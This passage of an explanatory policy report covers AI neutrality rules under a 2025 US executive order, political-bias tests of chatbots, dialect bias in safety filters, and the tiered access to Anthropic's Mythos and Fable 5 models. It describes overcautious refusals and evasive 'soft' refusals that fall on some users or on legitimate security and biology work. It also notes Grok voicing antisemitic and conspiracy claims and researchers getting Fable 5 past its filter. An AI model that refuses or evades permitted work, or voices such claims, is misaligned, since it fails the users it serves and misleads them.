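The team then tried four published debiasing prompts, which tell a model to be unbiased or to ignore protected characteristics, on three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was larger on the normative tests, but the prompts also made models replace some correct factual answers with wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer, once told to be fair, that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them distinguish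 between groups when they shouldn't.

This is good evidence that a blanket instruction can make answers less accurate, which is roughly what happened to Gemini. It is weaker evidence about current products, because companies have replaced these models and people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. The legal test also uses only 66 distinct situations, reworded many times.

The normative tests are open to dispute, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. One question is about making a greater effort to recruit management analysts from a particular group, and the answer counted as correct is "Black Americans". The Trump administration would probably call that answer ideological, but it would have little reason to object to the descriptive tests, which penalise models for suppressing facts about race and sex.

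### The 2025 order and what vendors must disclose

Executive Order 14319, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy:

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
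- Ideological neutrality. A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The last exception lets a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about its judgements, for example by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). The FTC's theory of deception similarly allows a company to steer a model if it tells users it is doing so. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so a vendor can't excuse false answers by disclosing them.

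In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order. It requires them to ask every language model vendor for four things, most of which large developers already publish: an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

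An agency that needs more information, perhaps for a public chatbot, can ask about the system prompt, the content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That apparently includes American states, so a vendor might have to explain changes it made because of Colorado's law.

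Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data "where practicable". This limit is sensible because an agency can test a model's neutrality by asking it questions, and each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The memorandum exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems, but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models acquired under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check them before use.

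The mandatory rules cover only models that produce text. Agencies follow the guidance "where practicable" for image generators, although the order's first example of the problem was a set of images. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies applied the principles in 2026

The Interior Department's early guidance, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), told purchasing staff in January to get enough information from vendors to judge compliance, but largely referred them to the budget office for details.

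The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) went much further in May by providing a complete contract clause. The clause defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, and doesn't mention DEI. Contractors must test for demographic as well as political bias. Where feasible, they must use prompt pairs, which make the same request from two opposing sides. If a contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend use of the affected functions. The clause doesn't cover the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories, because officials were still deciding how to apply it to research.

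The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had more trouble with its AI contract clause. It published drafts in March and June, and the June draft drew over 75 comments. One contractors' group wrote that its members, who often resell or build on other companies' models, "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Companies also worried about protecting their secrets, though the June draft had already exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

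GSA's final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any material change that makes a model noticeably more biased or less truthful. The government may also run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

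The Pentagon followed on October 20 with template contract language that its purchasing offices can adapt to each product's risks. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory.

A weakness of all these terms is that agencies rely heavily on what vendors tell them. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the budget office for accepting vendors' own test scores. Hickok also criticised it for requiring changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", when most leading developers already had contracts. GSA has the right to test models itself, which partly addresses the first criticism if it has the staff to do so.

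### What the laboratories promise, and how they measure it

The leading laboratories' written policies largely agree with the two principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to be objective by default and to present the main positions on contested moral and political questions, but to avoid false balance where the evidence clearly supports one side. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should basically never lie, even to be kind. On divisive political questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself, though business customers can change some of these defaults. Google says Gemini should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user requests one.

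In July 2025, by contrast, Musk's xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line within days, after Grok praised Hitler.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measurement of political bias in late 2025. In October OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity the most. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That figure makes the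 models look less biased on political questions than they are, because most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and computer code.

Anthropic's November test used 1,350 prompt pairs. One prompt might ask for an essay defending a Democratic policy and the other for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A Claude model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic published the test so others could repeat it, and acknowledged that the way it set up competitors' models might have affected their scores.

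The small differences among the top four mean little, especially when one competitor's model did the grading. A model can also be even-handed without being truthful. If it wrote equally good essays for and against a link between vaccines and autism, it would do well on a test of paired prompts, although only one essay could be accurate. An agency therefore needs separate tests for the two principles.

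People may also see bias that a model's grading misses. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. An accurate answer can sound partisan to someone who dislikes it, so perceived slant doesn't prove bias, but it matters to a government that wants every citizen to trust its chatbot.

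Companies have since replaced the models in all these studies, and not every developer reports on bias. Hickok found that, in its model card for Grok 4, xAI admitted political bias but said little about how it reduced that bias, and that the card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias".

### Whether a government can test for neutrality

Critics object that the order demands neutrality but is itself partisan. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism as parts of DEI but names no right-wing ideology. At the signing, President Trump said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Some of the listed concepts also raise factual questions, such as whether employers treat identical applications differently by race. Researchers have measured this, and a truth-seeking model should report what they found.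 A vendor worried about its contract might train the model to avoid the subject, much as Gemini avoided harmless requests.

The contract language is still vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared it could become code for views that officials dislike (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but would have less room to do so under the shorter final clause than under the drafts.

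Enforcement so far gives the critics more reason for doubt. Hickok's organisation and others told the budget office that Grok had promoted a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust's death toll. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok. If officials punish only left-leaning errors, the test will be biased even if the contract's definition is neutral.

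The administration replies that the order governs only what the government buys. The order says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. That is a reasonable position for a customer. A tax office shouldn't use a chatbot that favours one party, and somebody has to check that it doesn't. Companies can still sell any model they like to everyone else.

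The strength of the reply depends on what a vendor has to change. A vendor that can meet the terms with a special system prompt for federal users can leave its public product unchanged. But the order tells agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and a company that changes its training to comply will probably change the model for all its customers. The government is also the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) pointed out, so companies have a reason to consider its wishes even without a direct demand.

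American courts limit what the government can do as a customer. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking on public matters. In 2013 it struck down a condition that required groups receiving federal AIDS funding to adopt the government's position on prostitution as their own. By analogy, the government could probably specify how its own chatbot answers, but would have more trouble cancelling a contract because of what a company's public chatbot says.

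Agencies could make the test easier to trust by applying the Energy Department's definition, which treats all viewpoints alike, and publishing each model's results. They would have to keep current questions private but could release them after each round. Outsiders could then check whether the government had asked equally hard questions of both sides, without any vendor having to disclose its weights.

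## Safety filters and restricted access that treat users unequally

AI companies use safety filters to block some requests, and they reserve their most capable models for customers they have vetted. Both measures reduce misuse, but they can burden some groups more than others. Researchers first measured this unequal burden in hate speech filters. In 2026, Anthropic's decisions about who could use its Claude Mythos models raised a similar problem with access to entire models.

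### How a filter's threshold works

A typical filter estimates how likely each message is to be harmful and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A company might accept a lot of wrongful blocking to stop one recipe for a biological weapon, but not to stop one insult.

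Using the same threshold for everyone doesn't guarantee equal errors. Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 100, and harmful messages average 75 in both standard English and African American English. Harmless messages average 30 in standard English but 40 in African American English, because the filter has learned to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, the filter makes these errors per 1,000 messages of each kind:

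| Threshold | Harmful messages missed (either dialect) | Harmless messages blocked, standard English | Harmless messages blocked, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 159 | 23 | 91 |
| 50 | 48 | 91 | 252 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 adds 68 wrongful blocks for standard English and 161 for African American English. The company could instead set a separate threshold of 70 for African American English. That would reduce wrongful blocks in the dialect to 23, but the filter would miss 369 harmful messages written in it, and abusers could imitate the dialect to get through.

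The fairness conflict in the Colorado dispute comes from real differences between groups, but the ten-point difference here comes from errors in the filter. A filter that processed the dialect accurately could treat both groups equally without missing more harm.

### From hate speech to chatbot refusals

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. People labelling the tweets were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so part of the bias came from the labelling.

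Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained filters on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same bias against African American English in all of them. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reduced this bias by training a filter to recognise abuse while penalising it for relying on signs of the dialect. Wrongful flags on African American English fell substantially, and the filter detected hate speech almost as well as before.

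Chatbots can also treat users differently based on what they reveal about themselves. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested an older ChatGPT model by introducing imaginary users and then making requests it might refuse. ChatGPT refused Los Angeles Chargers football fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5% on requests for censored information, 7% on right-leaning political requests and 10% on left-leaning ones. It treated Dallas Cowboys fans, who tend to be conservative, much like users who said they were conservative. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may know many such details, although few people introduce themselves by naming their team.

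A more recent paper, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), tested Google's open-weight model Gemma-3 with about 2,200 prompts per group and counted "soft" refusals, in which the model evades a request without openly declining it. Gemma-3 did this for 28.6% of prompts from users described as Black and 20.0% from users described as white. When the prompts used African American English without stating a race, the rate was 5.3%, against 4.3% for the white comparison group, a gap of about 20 answers that could be chance. The model seems to have reacted to the mention of race far more than to the dialect. The whole dataset had just 38 open refusals, so a test that counted only those would have missed nearly all of these evasions.

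Fairness training can also reduce a model's refusals overall while making them less equal across groups. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 11% of prompts in each dialect when given the African American English and standard English versions together. After fairness training, it refused 5.46% of the African American English prompts and 2.85% of the standard English ones.

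Filters can also protect some targets of abuse better than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that refused to write stereotypes about Mexican people but wrote them about French people.

None of these studies shows how often the newest commercial filters block real users. Developers test how often filters block harmless prompts overall. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a new filter wrongly flagged 4% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" But a single average doesn't show whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group of users.

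### What European law requires of filters

Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to apply their content rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and with due regard to users' fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. A social network that knew its filter wrongly removed far more posts by one ethnic group, and did nothing, would struggle to meet that standard. But the article doesn't set a maximum error rate or require equal error rates across groups.

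Other parts of the Act make errors easier to challenge. Services that host users' content must give reasons for removing it. Online platforms, except small ones, must also offer a free complaints process and can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. Services must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. These figures might show that a filter works worse in Maltese than in German, but not that it works worse for German speakers of Turkish origin.

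Article 14(4) fits chatbots less well because it covers services that transmit or store information for their users, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 may be more useful. It covers services available to the public and prohibits practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally. A company can defend such a practice by showing it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing biological weapons would easily count as a legitimate aim, but the company would still have to explain why it couldn't use a less biased filter.

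### Why testing for bias needs sensitive data

To find out whether a filter wrongly blocks one ethnic group more often, a company has to know which users belong to that group. The GDPR prohibits using data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the rule also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly. Even sorting messages by dialect could therefore count as handling sensitive data.

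Explicit consent is one exception, but it can produce a misleading sample because the people a filter has repeatedly blocked may be the least willing to tell the company their ethnicity.

In its original form, the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this was strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't work. They had to secure the data, limit who could see it, keep it from other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

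That helped with tools for hiring or credit but not with most content filters, which aren't on the Act's high-risk list. The amendments of July 2026 extended the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use them, but kept the strict necessity requirement. A chatbot developer now has a much better legal case for checking its filter by ethnic group. However, the permission doesn't require it to check, and users don't have to supply the data.

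Researchers often avoid the privacy problem by inventing users, as in the Chargers and Gemma-3 studies. Invented users work well for comparing a model's answers to the same request from different people, but they can't show how many real users a filter wrongly blocks, because real users ask different questions and write in their own ways. To learn that, someone has to read a sample of blocked conversations and decide which were harmless, which intrudes on privacy even before anyone asks about ethnicity.

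### How Project Glasswing chose its members

If a company doesn't trust its filters to stop dangerous requests, it can limit who uses the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely, Fortune (2026) reported. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

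The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

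In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

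With only a few hundred places, this is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible. When Microsoft repairs a flaw, every small business that installs the update benefits. But a town's water company may depend on control software that nobody else uses, and an attack on the company would never affect 100 million people. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

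Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations without access to Mythos spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. Many smaller security companies had a commercial reason to worry, since they couldn't use the model but their competitors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could. Axios noted that selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. This gives outsiders a reason to want to see how the companies choose who gets access, though it doesn't make the danger less real. The US government has since helped choose trusted partners, without publishing its criteria.

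### Keeping software flaws secret until someone fixes them

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it also withheld the details of the flaws the model had found, saying that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding on the date it claimed, but the hash doesn't let anyone judge how serious the flaw is before the document is released.

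By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing them. A large company can assign engineers to handle many reports, while a volunteer who maintains a popular open-source program may have only a few free evenings. A fixed publication deadline applies equally to both, but it is much harder on the volunteer and on everyone who uses the program.

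Keeping flaws secret for longer would give volunteers more time to fix them, but users would not know about flaws that an attacker might find independently. Helping volunteers with repairs reduces both problems. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for AI work, but a person still has to check that each patch is right.

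### Fable 5 and the requests it passes to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards. Its filters sent attempts to copy the model's abilities, and certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Users who triggered the filters therefore usually got a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

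The Decoder reported that Anthropic said this would leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected. That figure is an average across users. Someone planning a holiday is unlikely to be affected, but a security researcher may touch on a filtered subject in every session. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*).

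Anthropic had expected such complaints. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", with the threshold set so low that the filter blocks many requests the company considers probably harmless. The margin limits the damage when someone gets past the filter, because most tricks unlock only the harmless requests near the threshold.

Anthropic widened that margin further after the government's export-control directive on June 12. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that many weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's own account, then, the change disrupted programmers' work and removed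 little danger, although it helped the company get its model back on sale.

The limits on biology were stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked because Anthropic's tests showed that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful biology can look very similar. For instance, scientists developing the blood-pressure drug captopril first isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone.

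In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but the filter still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Their exclusion is easier to justify than a dialect speaker's, because their questions overlap with dangerous ones. But neither of Anthropic's posts gives error rates by language, country or type of user, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter also makes mistakes unrelated to danger.

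### How users get verified

Hugging Face found during its investigation of the July breach that filters can't always distinguish a defender from an attacker. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a filter can't detect. Vetting gives the company evidence about the person.

In October, Anthropic expanded its program for security work, which has three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It has also opened a similar program for life scientists. Other programs offer only results or funding.

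| Scheme | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects for the importance of their software and their security | Mythos models |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who pass vetting | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks on cyber work |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists who pass vetting | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks on biology |
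| Claude Security | Business customers on an Enterprise plan | Flaws and suggested patches that Mythos finds in their own code |
| AI for Science | Researchers who pass a biosecurity check | Credits, but no special access |

OpenAI runs its own vetting and gave approved security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, Axios reported in June.

Anthropic's rules for AI for Science make its decisions "final and binding", and the company doesn't reply individually to unsuccessful applicants. That is tolerable for a grant, since a rejected researcher can still buy the ordinary service. The same approach would be harsher for the two verification programmes, which are now the main route to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains how to apply to them but doesn't describe an appeal process.

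An appeal needn't weaken security. A second reviewer could reconsider the application, and Anthropic could give a general reason for the refusal, such as doubt about the applicant's employer or weak account security. An impostor might use more detailed reasons to apply successfully. Anthropic could also publish how many applicants it accepts by country and size of organisation.

Small institutions face practical obstacles even when the criteria are neutral. A large bank's security department can document its work and controls, while a freelance researcher who looks for flaws may have neither an employer nor a contract to show. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is to build Mythos into security products whose users receive only a patch or an alert. This is safer than giving them the model and reaches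 many more organisations, but a researcher can't use a list of patches to investigate a new kind of attack.

Foreign researchers' access depends on the US government as well as on the company. The June directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). When the company restored Mythos 5, American organisations got access before Glasswing's foreign partners. A person's nationality is poor evidence of what they intend to do with a model, though a government may reasonably worry that a hostile state could pressure its citizens abroad.

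### Whether any fairness law applies

No law discussed here gives anyone a general right to use an AI model or requires a developer to choose its customers fairly. The rules on hiring and credit apply to companies that use AI to make those decisions, not to companies deciding who can buy it. The Digital Services Act governs restrictions on content, and the AI Act doesn't list access to a powerful model among its high-risk uses.

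General anti-discrimination law sets some limits on whom companies can refuse. In the United States, a federal law from 1866 prohibits racial discrimination in making contracts, but a rejected applicant has to prove that race caused the refusal. Courts have disagreed about whether it also stops private companies from turning away non-citizens. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act expressly covers citizenship and primary language, but it protects people within the state and usually requires proof of intentional discrimination. If a federal order requires a company to exclude foreigners, the company has a strong defence against such claims.

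The EU's Race Equality Directive doesn't cover unequal treatment based on nationality, so it would give little help to a French laboratory that lost access because it was French. An applicant rejected for being small would get even less help, since size isn't a protected characteristic.

Competition law could help a small security company if a dominant developer refused to supply it but supplied its rivals. Such cases are hard to win, especially in American courts, which rarely force a company to deal with anyone. They also take years, and by then an open-weight model may offer the same abilities to the rejected company and to attackers.
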